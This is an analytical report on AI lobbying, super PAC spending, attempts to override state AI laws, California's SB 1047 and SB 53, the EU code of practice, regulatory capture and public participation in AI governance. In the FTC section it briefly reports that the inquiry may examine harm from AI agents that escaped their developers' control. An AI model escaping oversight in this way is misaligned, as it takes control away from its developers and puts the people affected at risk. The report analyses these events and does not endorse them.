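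| Aim | One light national rule for AI | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

In 2025, Meta set up two funds of its own to influence state politics. One, the American Technology Excellence Project, promised "tens of millions" of dollars for friendly candidates, according to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025). The other worked in California, where Meta initially pledged $20 million, one month before the governor had to decide on a frontier AI law.

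The share of candidates elected is a poor measure of what the money achieved, because Leading the Future backed many people in safe seats. Most of the candidates it backed in riskier races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Its Republican arm spent more than $500,000 each on Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, and both lost. Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, lost even though two committees spent $4.8 million supporting her, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024.

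The networks' clearest contest was the June primary for a seat in Manhattan, where one candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written New York's frontier AI bill. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost, so spending alone didn't decide the race, and voters had other reasons to choose between the candidates.

Public First did better elsewhere. It helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI laws, and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's. It also spent more than $1.6 million on Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who survived a challenge from her left (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*). Wiener and Rutinel might have won without help, since Democrats won widely that year.

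Both networks mostly stopped spending after the primaries. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that by late October they had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. Advertising has more effect in primaries because voters know less about the candidates. AI had also become unpopular, and two-thirds of voters told NBC's exit poll that it would do society more harm than good. In September Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million.

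Leading the Future may have wanted to frighten sitting politicians more than to elect new ones. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, told Wired that Leading the Future's message to lawmakers was "Be afraid". If this worked, lawmakers would have decided not to introduce some bills, which can't be seen in election results. The new Congress offers a partial test, because Democrats who won while attacking AI companies have already promised investigations.

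### The attempt to override state laws

Leading the Future and Public First disagreed most about preemption, which means a federal law that overrides state ones. Companies that dislike state AI laws say that 50 sets of rules would slow them down. Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has passed almost nothing to replace them. The first serious attempt came in 2025, inside Trump's large tax and spending bill, and its wording changed several times:

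| Date | What the text did | Who wanted the change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025, House bill | Stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years | House Republicans, with support from large technology companies |
| June, Senate version | Tied the ban to federal money for broadband | Senator Ted Cruz, partly to satisfy the Senate's budget rules |
| 29 June, compromise | Cut the ban to five years and exempted some laws on children and on performers' likenesses | Senator Marsha Blackburn, who abandoned the deal a day later |
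| 1 July, final bill | No ban | 99 senators, with one against |

In June, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had urged senators to pass the ten-year ban on state AI laws. OpenAI had asked for relief from state laws in March. Eight large technology companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft, had spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of the year, according to Issue One's *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes, Big Tech's Lobbying*. That money covered many other subjects, but the ban's failure is among the companies' clearest lobbying defeats.

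Opponents of the ban included 40 state attorneys general, many Republican governors, parents' groups and Amodei, who wrote in The New York Times that it was "far too blunt an instrument". The compromise ended when Blackburn changed her mind. She represents Tennessee, where musicians had won a law against AI copies of their voices. The senators had their own reasons for their votes, so Anthropic probably had little influence on the result.

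Republican leaders tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill and failed. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order instead. A president cannot cancel a state law, so the order set up a Justice Department team to sue states and told officials to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws they considered burdensome. A draft that leaked in November had criticised California's SB 53 and a Colorado law by name. The signed version named only Colorado's, and it said the national law Trump wanted should leave state child-safety rules alone. Republican governors had complained about the draft, and child safety was the exception that had mattered most to Blackburn.

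The order gave the companies part of what the Senate had refused them. It is less secure than a statute, because judges may reject the lawsuits and the next president can withdraw it. By then, Build American AI, a nonprofit attached to Leading the Future, was spending $10 million on advertisements for a single federal law. Anthropic later moved closer to the other companies' position by giving Congress its own draft bill, which would have overridden parts of state law. By July 2026, as Fakti.bg noted, the companies had still not persuaded Congress to block state AI laws.

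### California from SB 1047 to SB 53

California matters more than other states because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. In February 2024 Wiener, then a state senator, introduced SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for catastrophic risks, be able to shut them down, and hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic wrote in July that it would support the bill if Wiener changed it, and he accepted many of its requests in August.

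The table compares the main drafts of SB 1047, and of the law that eventually replaced it, with the texts that the legislature passed.

| Bill | Earlier draft | Text as passed | Who had asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | The attorney general could seek penalties for unsafe practices before any harm | Penalties only after harm or an imminent threat, though he could still ask a court to stop the company | Anthropic |
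| SB 1047 | A new state agency for frontier models | No new agency | Anthropic |
| SB 1047 | Criminal penalties for lying to the state about safety | Civil penalties only | Start-up investors, including Y Combinator |
| SB 53 | Yearly outside audits from 2030 | No audits | Industry groups had fought audits in several states |
| SB 53 | The same publication duties for every large model's developer | Full duties only for companies with over $500 million in revenue | Start-up investors had said such rules would hurt small firms |

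When Wiener announced the August changes, he named Anthropic and said he had accepted some, but not all, of its proposals. Anthropic's influence is therefore well documented, and it weakened the bill. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The *MisAnthropic* signatories were right that Anthropic had tried to weaken the California bill, but OpenAI, Google and Meta had wanted no bill at all.

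California's legislature passed SB 1047, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models according to their size rather than how people used them. This was a common argument among the bill's opponents, who included Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had founded an AI company. More than 100 current and former lab employees had asked him to sign. Newsom had signed 17 other AI bills in the previous month, so he was not opposed to all regulation, and as a governor with national ambitions he had reasons to avoid a fight with the state's richest industry. The evidence that lobbying caused the veto is fairly strong but indirect.

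Newsom then asked Li and two other academics to advise on a better approach. Their June 2025 report recommended that labs publish more about their safety work, get outside assessments and protect whistleblowers. Wiener turned much of it into SB 53, which requires companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It doesn't require them to prove that a model is safe or to be able to shut it down. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, days after the audit requirement was removed.

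OpenAI did not endorse SB 53. In August it had asked Newsom to treat any company that signed a federal testing agreement or the European code of practice as already obeying California's rules. The final law lets companies follow a federal rule instead only for incident reports, and only if the state judges that rule to be at least as strict. Newsom signed the law exactly a year after his veto. OpenAI said it was pleased that the state had created a path towards agreement with federal rules.

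The opponents of SB 1047 gained a year's delay and a much milder law. Several of them had asked California to leave the subject to Congress, but it did not.

OpenAI's public position changed further in 2026. It had offered voluntary cooperation in March 2025, but in June 2026 it published its blueprint for a federal framework that Congress would have to pass into law. The government had begun to intervene in model releases that month, so a written law may have looked more predictable than a president's requests. But OpenAI had wanted a single national standard all along, and millions of dollars from Brockman were still supporting candidates who opposed the states' laws.

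New York's law was weakened in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned labs from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offenders. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after its sponsors, including Bores, agreed to remove the ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. Hochul and technology companies had wanted the law to be closer to California's. Leading the Future still spent its $8 million against Bores six months later.

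### Who helped to write Europe's code

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes duties on companies that make general-purpose models, and a code of practice sets out how they can meet those duties. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society signed up to help write the code. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, including Yoshua Bengio, so the AI safety community also had access to the process.

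Model developers had more access than other participants. They could attend separate workshops with the experts in charge, while most others sent written comments or joined large online meetings, where they could submit questions and vote for other people's. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained about this in 2025. There was some reason for the workshops, since only the developers know in detail how they train and test their models. The two groups also estimated that the digital industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, including €10 million by Meta, the biggest spender.

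The experts published three drafts before the final code of 10 July 2025, and the companies got several changes they wanted. The second draft required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third made that assessment optional, and civil rights groups objected. The final code requires companies to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. These are closer than discrimination to what safety researchers and the labs already worried about.

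In early 2025, Google criticised the requirement for outside testing in Europe's draft code. The final code kept the requirement but exempted companies whose model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or who cannot find a qualified tester. This was a partial success for Google. California, by contrast, dropped its rule on outside testing two months after the code appeared.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, even though it had attended the workshops and spent more on lobbying in Brussels than any other technology company. It said that the code went beyond the AI Act and created legal uncertainty. Meta must still obey the Act, and has to find another way to prove its compliance.

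## Is AI regulation being captured, and by whom?

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the industry, or another special interest, instead of the public. A company that gets its way in a law has influenced it, but that alone is not capture. People who want strict AI rules and people who want almost none both accuse their opponents of capture, and some of the accusers have money at stake.

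### What a finding of capture needs

The economist George Stigler set out the best-known theory of capture in 1971. He concluded that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson, *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026), at a time when many people assumed that governments imposed it on reluctant industries. A government can keep out newcomers, fix prices or pay subsidies, which no company can do for itself. A few companies each gain a lot from such a rule, while millions of customers each lose a little, so the companies have more reason to organise. Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be stricter where railways carried freight over short distances and so competed most directly with trucks.

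In a 2006 review, the economist Ernesto Dal Bó distinguished two meanings of regulatory capture. In the narrow sense, a monopoly manipulates the agency that is supposed to control it. In the broad sense, special interests affect government intervention of any kind. Almost every successful lobbying campaign is capture in the broad sense, so the word is much less useful as an accusation when used that way.

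Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), thought that scholars diagnosed capture too readily. Carpenter proposed that anyone making the charge should show three things:

1. There is a public interest that the accuser can state and defend.
2. The policy departs from that interest and moves towards what the industry wants.
3. The industry acted to bring this about, and its action plausibly caused a good part of the change.

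Carpenter and Moss also described corrosive capture, a form Stigler's theory had neglected, in which companies weaken rules instead of asking for rules that keep rivals out. They distinguished strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, in which the rules still do some good but less than they should.

Regulatory capture doesn't require bribery. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that officials find it hard not to defer to companies that know far more than they do, and Kwak describes how shared identity and status can also lead to capture. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies could capture AI regulation too, since they all have reasons to want rules that protect them from AI.

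The public interest is especially hard to define for AI. In 2024, researchers asked policy specialists what AI regulation should achieve and got 14 goals, from preventing harm to encouraging innovation. A mild law may look like a success to someone who cares most about innovation, but like the result of capture to someone who cares most about preventing disasters.

### How companies try to influence the rules

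Those answers come from Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed the interviewees a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

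| Method | Interviews that named it, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: deciding which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 | Arguing that rules would lose the United States a race with China |
| Advocacy: direct contact with officials | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture: influence over research | 10 | Funding university labs that lack computing power |
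| Information management: choosing what officials get to know | 9 | OpenAI publishing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Politicians wanting to be close to "the cool tech CEO" |
| Media capture: influence over the press | 7 | Sponsored articles and events held jointly with news outlets |

The counts show how often specialists thought a method was important, not how well it works. The list may have prompted some answers, and Wei and colleagues did not choose the interviewees at random. The interviews took place before California's first frontier AI bill and the AI super PACs.

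Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly about corrosive capture, which would leave the country with weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said companies did not need legal barriers when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

Some interviewees counted companies' voluntary safety policies as agenda-setting. They feared that documents such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy would become the starting point for any law. But the framework behind that policy came from METR, an outside safety research group, so the policy can look like either a success for outside researchers or an attempt by the industry to write its own rules.

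In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles. They compiled a list of 27 mechanisms to look for, in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, influence through the market, evasion of the law, and influence over research and public debate. Of the articles, 25 came from a collection their own experts had made, and 75 from Reuters' coverage around three international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

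The study found 249 instances, most often attempts to frame the debate and cases where companies had broken or stretched existing laws. The most common justification, in 16 of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

The results depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but in only 3% of those from Reuters. Two researchers labelled each article separately. They initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion and dropped the cases they could not agree on.

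Birhane and colleagues' list of capture mechanisms is also very broad. It includes "playing victim", or complaining in public about unfair rules, and it counts a breach of copyright law as capture even if no rule changes. It doesn't separately list companies asking for stricter rules to hold back their rivals. Birhane and colleagues acknowledged that they could not show any effect on regulation, so their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency goes well beyond their data. The list is more useful as a guide to what investigators might look for.

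### Do companies overwhelm regulators with evidence?

American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before making the rule final. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has warned of "information capture", in which well-funded companies can gain an advantage in this process by submitting large amounts of technical material.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues tested part of this idea in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026). They collected comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, removed duplicates and anything under two pages, and analysed the remaining 2,664. They used language models to extract every source the comments cited, and checked samples by hand.

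Businesses cited less evidence than every other kind of organisation. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Tran and colleagues had expected companies to rely on their own research more than others do, but found no reliable difference. Thirty-eight commenters made 55% of all self-citations, and 13 of these commenters were civil society organisations, while 10 were businesses.

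Tran and colleagues found "little support" for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. This fits the 2024 interviews, in which only one specialist raised companies overloading officials with information as a problem. But a company with good access may not need to cite much in a public comment, because it can present its case in a private meeting. Tran's study also could not show which comments changed a rule, and many of the 40 proposals have not led to a rule.

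A public comment may have no effect even when an agency discusses it at length. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argued that agencies mention comments partly to protect a rule from legal challenge.

### Is light-touch policy the capture?

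Many critics think industry has already captured AI regulation, because the United States has so few binding rules for AI. Lina Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, under President Biden. In October 2026 she dismissed the White House Accord and called on Congress to act, saying that self-regulation by large technology companies had been "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

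The accord is good evidence for her side, since it grew out of a draft that Mark Zuckerberg circulated and has no penalties. The president's order against state AI laws, which followed lobbying by the companies, is also good evidence for it.

It is harder to show that the companies caused the policy. Trump favoured light regulation before Zuckerberg wrote anything, and officials have their own reason for it, which is to stay ahead of China. Industry also makes this argument, so officials may have picked it up from companies or reached it on their own. Tran and colleagues note Carpenter's warning that a rule matching one group's wishes does not establish capture. Birhane and colleagues weaken their case by treating a government's use of industry's arguments as a mechanism of capture in itself.

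Some of the richest companies in the world wanted a ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a bill. That is evidence against the broadest claim of regulatory capture.

Some people defend light regulation on principle. Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues that long-standing general laws against fraud and injury already cover AI, and that judges can adapt them case by case. He thinks that laws written for one technology go out of date quickly and that large companies are best placed to influence them, so fewer such laws would mean less capture. His argument relies on theory and the history of earlier technologies, so it does not show that any existing AI law has protected large companies. His approach also offers little protection against a disaster that courts could address only afterwards.

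### Are safety rules a barrier against rivals?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI "czar", accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Clark had just published an essay describing AI systems as powerful and not fully understood by their makers. Albergotti (2025), drawing on long experience of corporate spin, judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Dario Amodei were not faking their fears. He also quoted Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agreed that Anthropic's staff were sincere but thought the company hypocritical for building the technology it warned about.

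Sincere people can still help a company gain from regulation. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle gave the example of laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell illegal alcohol on those days. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that AI safety campaigners can similarly teach lawmakers to see a new technology mainly as a source of harm, which gives industry lobbyists an opening to shape the resulting rules in their favour. If Sacks is right about Anthropic, the company acts as both safety campaigner and self-interested lobbyist.

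The FTC's current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, made a similar charge on 15 September 2026, a few days after Amodei called for slower AI development. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competing labs could discuss certain safety issues. Ferguson did not name Anthropic and said he was giving a personal opinion. He said companies that wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption were "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge".

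The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also reported that Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a small group of companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Antitrust experts doubted that Amodei needed a waiver, since existing law allows some cooperation to prevent disasters. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for one either.

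Ferguson's antitrust point is the more serious part of his charge. If the leading labs agreed to slow down together, none would have to fear being overtaken by another, and they would probably keep their lead. That could be worth accepting if the danger is as great as Amodei believes, but the public would need a way to check that the labs talked only about safety.

The claim about barriers is weaker, because Anthropic has often opposed the kind of rule that would create one. Requiring a government licence to build advanced AI would be the classic barrier in Stigler's sense. Clark said in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Anthropic later asked California to weaken SB 1047. Amodei replied to Sacks's attack that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. He added that the California law his company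 had supported exempted small firms.

The bills themselves mostly bear him out on small firms:

| Rule | Who would carry the burden |
|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Developers of models costing more than $100 million to train |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Full duties for frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Federal licensing, as proposed in 2023 | Any company working on advanced AI, depending on how Congress defined it |

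These thresholds protect start-ups, but a large company could still gain an advantage from regulation over its larger rivals. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a big company may want the law to require what it already does, so that its competitors have to spend money catching up. Anthropic was already publishing a safety policy when SB 53 required large developers to do so. But the cost of such a policy is tiny for Google or Meta, so the law cannot have given Anthropic much of an advantage.

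The White House Accord may matter more in future because its text allows for turning its four layers of control into law. Anthropic and OpenAI already had most of these layers or had promised them. If they became law, a smaller developer would have to create the same teams and committees unless Congress exempted it.

Ferguson's own account of the market also casts some doubt on his suspicion. In August he had called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" and said that the cost of building a competitive model appeared to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). This suggests that the leading labs have not yet kept rivals out, though such strong competition also gives them more reason to try.

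### Who gains from crying capture?

Accusations of capture can also be a lobbying tactic. If voters believe every safety rule is a trick by large companies, they will be less likely to support any rule, which benefits companies that want no rules. Wei and colleagues doubted the sincerity of some accusations for this reason, citing the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as one example. Its founders later became major donors to the Leading the Future super PACs. Sacks is a technology investor, and Gomez's company competes with Anthropic.

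Neither the accusations nor Anthropic's warnings are false just because those making them have interests at stake. Each side's record is a better guide than its motives, especially if its position has changed with its interests. In 2023, Sam Altman urged Congress to license developers of advanced AI, but OpenAI opposed SB 1047 a year later. If OpenAI planned to shut out rivals through strict rules, it did not pursue that plan consistently.

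### The fellows in Congress

In 2023 critics accused Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, of regulatory capture. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a Politico article published that October, reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. It paid them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had effectively created the year before. Three senators leading the work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI and whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

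Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that the network would steer lawmakers' attention towards speculative disasters and away from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also thought licensing would entrench a few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which had close ties to Open Philanthropy. Tim Stretton of POGO called the arrangement a conflict of interest.

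Politico also found that Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, had sent a licensing proposal to about 40 congressional staff members and asked others who received it to keep it off the public internet. RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, said the document was unfinished and that funders did not influence its conclusions.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, choose fellows for their views on AI risk, or direct them to particular offices. But according to a 2022 planning document, the programme would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in catastrophic risks, though they need not hold any particular worldview. Heinrich's and Blumenthal's offices said that the senators made their own decisions, and Young's said that its fellow had little to do with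 AI policy. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, argued that rules on the most advanced models would cost rich companies most and so help smaller ones.

Levine was right about rules with high thresholds, like those California later wrote, but a broad licensing system could have had the effect Raji feared. The fellows had excellent access and may have helped put extreme risks on the agenda, but Congress never passed a licensing law, so the proposal did not result in a captured policy.

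Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, had invested in Anthropic but promised to give any returns to charity. Still, a group can distort policy without seeking a profit, and staff whose salaries come from one source deserve scrutiny whatever the funder's motives. Google and Microsoft had also funded congressional staff working on AI. One former staffer told Wei and colleagues that extra technical expertise sometimes made offices less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation.

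### The FTC's investigation of the labs

Capture can also happen after a law has passed, if officials do not enforce it. One specialist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said regulators had let technology companies break old rules for years, and gave the example of Facebook allowing landlords to target housing advertisements by race.

The FTC now has a chance to do better with AI. On 30 September 2026, the day after Ferguson attended the White House lunch, a spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The agency had taken early steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, according to a person with knowledge of the inquiry cited in The Indian Express's *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. The person said officials would examine whether the companies had used unfair or deceptive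 practices, and would probably look at harm from AI agents that escaped their developers' control. Officials planned to send formal demands for information and seek testimony from senior executives.

The inquiry is separate from the FTC's earlier study of the labs' partnerships with cloud companies (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, linked the inquiry's timing to scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. The agency had not announced any finding that a company broke the law.

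If the labs had fully captured the FTC, it would be unlikely to demand testimony from their executives. The inquiry also gives some support to Dickinson's view, because the FTC is applying a general law that long predates AI. But opening an investigation is easy, and whether the FTC imposes penalties or requires changes will be better evidence. Under Ferguson, the FTC has been less aggressive towards business in general and has aligned itself with Trump's priorities, so it may be more responsive to the White House than to the industry.

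Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the inquiry also covers METR. METR investigated some of the incidents and has seen evidence that the public has not, so its testimony could help the FTC check what the labs say. Its testimony could also make labs warier of giving evaluators access, if they expect anything an evaluator sees to reach the government.

### Which policies meet the test?

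Two of the changes that companies won come closest to meeting Carpenter's test, but each falls short on a different point. In California, the cause is clear, because SB 1047's author named Anthropic when he announced the amendments that weakened the bill. What served the public interest is disputed, because many opponents of the bill believed strict rules would hold back useful research. Someone who thinks preventing disasters should come first can reasonably call the amendments corrosive capture. Governor Newsom then vetoed the weakened bill, and his motives are less clear than the author's.

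In Europe, the public interest is easier to identify because lawmakers wrote it into the AI Act, which aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The drafters of the code of practice moved away from part of that aim when they made assessing large-scale discrimination optional. Companies had better access to the drafters than civil rights groups did, but no published document shows that a company's request caused this change. The experts in charge may have cared more about other risks, such as biological weapons.

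The charge that safety rules protect the leading labs does not currently hold, because the United States has no licensing law and the main state law does not apply to small firms. The charge may become stronger if Congress turns the accord into binding rules or grants the labs a broad antitrust exemption.

Better records could settle some of these questions. If the EU published companies' comments beside each draft of its code, readers could see whose wording it adopted. The FTC's demands may uncover internal emails, but the agency is looking for harm to consumers, so it may never ask how the companies tried to influence the rules.

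## Should the public have a say in what labs build, and how could it get one?

Even a government that companies don't control could ignore many of the people AI affects, so some philosophers and activists want the public to take part more directly in decisions about AI. Others think this would be slow, expensive and no fairer than relying on existing institutions. Part of the disagreement arises because people use "democratising AI" to mean several different things.

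### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, identified four goals that people have in mind when they use the phrase.

| What they want to democratise | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use | More people can use AI | A free chatbot |
| Development | More people can build or alter AI | A lab publishes its model's weights |
| Profits | More people share the money AI earns | A tax on AI companies pays for a basic income |
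| Governance | More people influence decisions about the other three | A citizens' assembly sets rules for releasing models |

These goals can conflict. AI tools for discovering drugs would help fairly few researchers, but other people could use them to design poisons, so the public might vote to restrict them. Seger and colleagues therefore put governance first, arguing that wider access is democratic only if the people it affects want it.

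Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI, justified publishing its model by warning against "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". But he was unelected too, and his company's decision could not be reversed. Publishing a model or making a chatbot free lets more people use the technology, but it doesn't give them a vote on what the company trains next.

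Sharing profits doesn't give people a say either. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, labs would promise to donate part of any year's profits above a threshold such as 1% of the world's economic output. That threshold is more than $1 trillion, several times what any company has ever earned in a year, so a lab could sign today at no immediate cost.

### The case for a public voice

Many democratic theorists believe that people should have a say in decisions that affect their interests. A writer in the socialist magazine Jacobin (2026) applied this idea to AI, arguing that the starting point should be who is affected and how deeply. The writer opposed leaving such decisions to lab leaders, engineers or shareholders, and thought nationalising the companies would not be enough.

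Taken literally, this principle would give almost everyone on Earth a vote on ChatGPT. A narrower version gives an equal say only to people who have no choice but to live under a decision. Most customers would not qualify because they can close their accounts, but anyone exposed to an epidemic that a model helped start would qualify. This version therefore supports public control over the most dangerous decisions, but not over a chatbot's tone.

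*A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) argues that developers owe people a hearing even when it doesn't improve the result, because ignoring them means not treating them as equals. It cites an experiment by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods among group members. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make people think it was fairer, but letting them discuss and change the division did, although 80% of the groups changed nothing.

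Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that the participants may simply have found that no better division existed. The experiment also measured whether the process felt fair, and a company could use that feeling to make people accept a bad decision. Wielinga and Buijsman therefore insist that decision-makers must be willing to take what participants say seriously.

A second argument is that a few companies should not make decisions this important on their own. The 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which Seger and colleagues blame largely on BP's cost-cutting, shows how much damage one company's choices can do to others. Annette Zimmermann, in *How to really democratize AI*, adds that companies cannot claim to be "aligned with democratic values" just because they operate in a democracy. *Position* (2025), a paper proposing a "right to AI", argues that the public should be able to influence AI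 models because companies trained them on material the public produced.

Defenders of the labs can reply that drug companies and aircraft makers also decide what to develop without a public vote. But those companies have to satisfy a public regulator before they can sell their products, so the comparison supports outside control over dangerous products, though not necessarily a public vote inside the company.

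A third argument is that closed networks miss problems that others would notice. Lin (2024), in *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, mentions an algorithm that American hospitals widely used to choose patients for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that it underestimated how ill Black patients were, because it predicted what patients would cost, and hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on others who were equally ill. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

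Researchers with access to the data found the fault, so the case is better evidence for letting outsiders inspect AI than for letting the public vote on it. The arguments about risk and private power do support giving people influence.

### The case against wider participation

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposed involving more people in more decisions about AI. He thought this would be largely redundant, because democracies already have institutions to govern technology, and he did not think AI created a need for a new source of legitimacy. He also argued that participation takes time and money in ways that lead to new injustices. (A cleaner with two jobs has less time to study model releases than a retired engineer.) He expected participation to create moral blind spots of its own, and did not think it was the right remedy for the injustices that lead people to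 demand it.

On the last objection, Lin explains that if democracy mainly means counting votes, a majority can outvote the minority that an AI system harms. Himmelreich instead proposed making the executive and administrative bodies that carry out public decisions more democratic. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) also argues for indirect democratic oversight, because direct participation could be too costly and burden citizens heavily.

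Lin's best reply is that existing institutions have the same faults. She cites research showing that American policy responds much more to industry and to people with the highest incomes than to the working and middle classes. New forms of participation are also hard to call redundant when Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. And a small group chosen at random, paid for its time and given expert advice, avoids much of the burden of mass participation. Himmelreich's strong objections to asking everyone about everything are therefore weaker when applied to asking a few people about one important question.

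In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (2025), Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues responded to eight common arguments against democratisation that they consider mistaken, while accepting that it may have drawbacks. One common objection is that the public lacks the necessary expertise. This is true of technical matters such as virology, but how much epidemic risk to accept in return for faster medical research is a question of values, on which experts have no special authority.

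There is some evidence that ordinary people can handle such questions. In 2019 two British citizens' juries considered whether an AI system should be as accurate as possible or able to explain its decisions. They preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidney transplants, but gave explanations at least as much weight in hiring and criminal justice.

A more serious difficulty is that governments move slowly. Amodei pointed out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that Congress can take four years to pass a law, and that in the same amount of time AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Governments can act much faster when they consult nobody, as the US government did in June 2026 when it used export controls on two Anthropic models. An accountable process has to be set up before an emergency, because there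 will be no time to consult the public during one.

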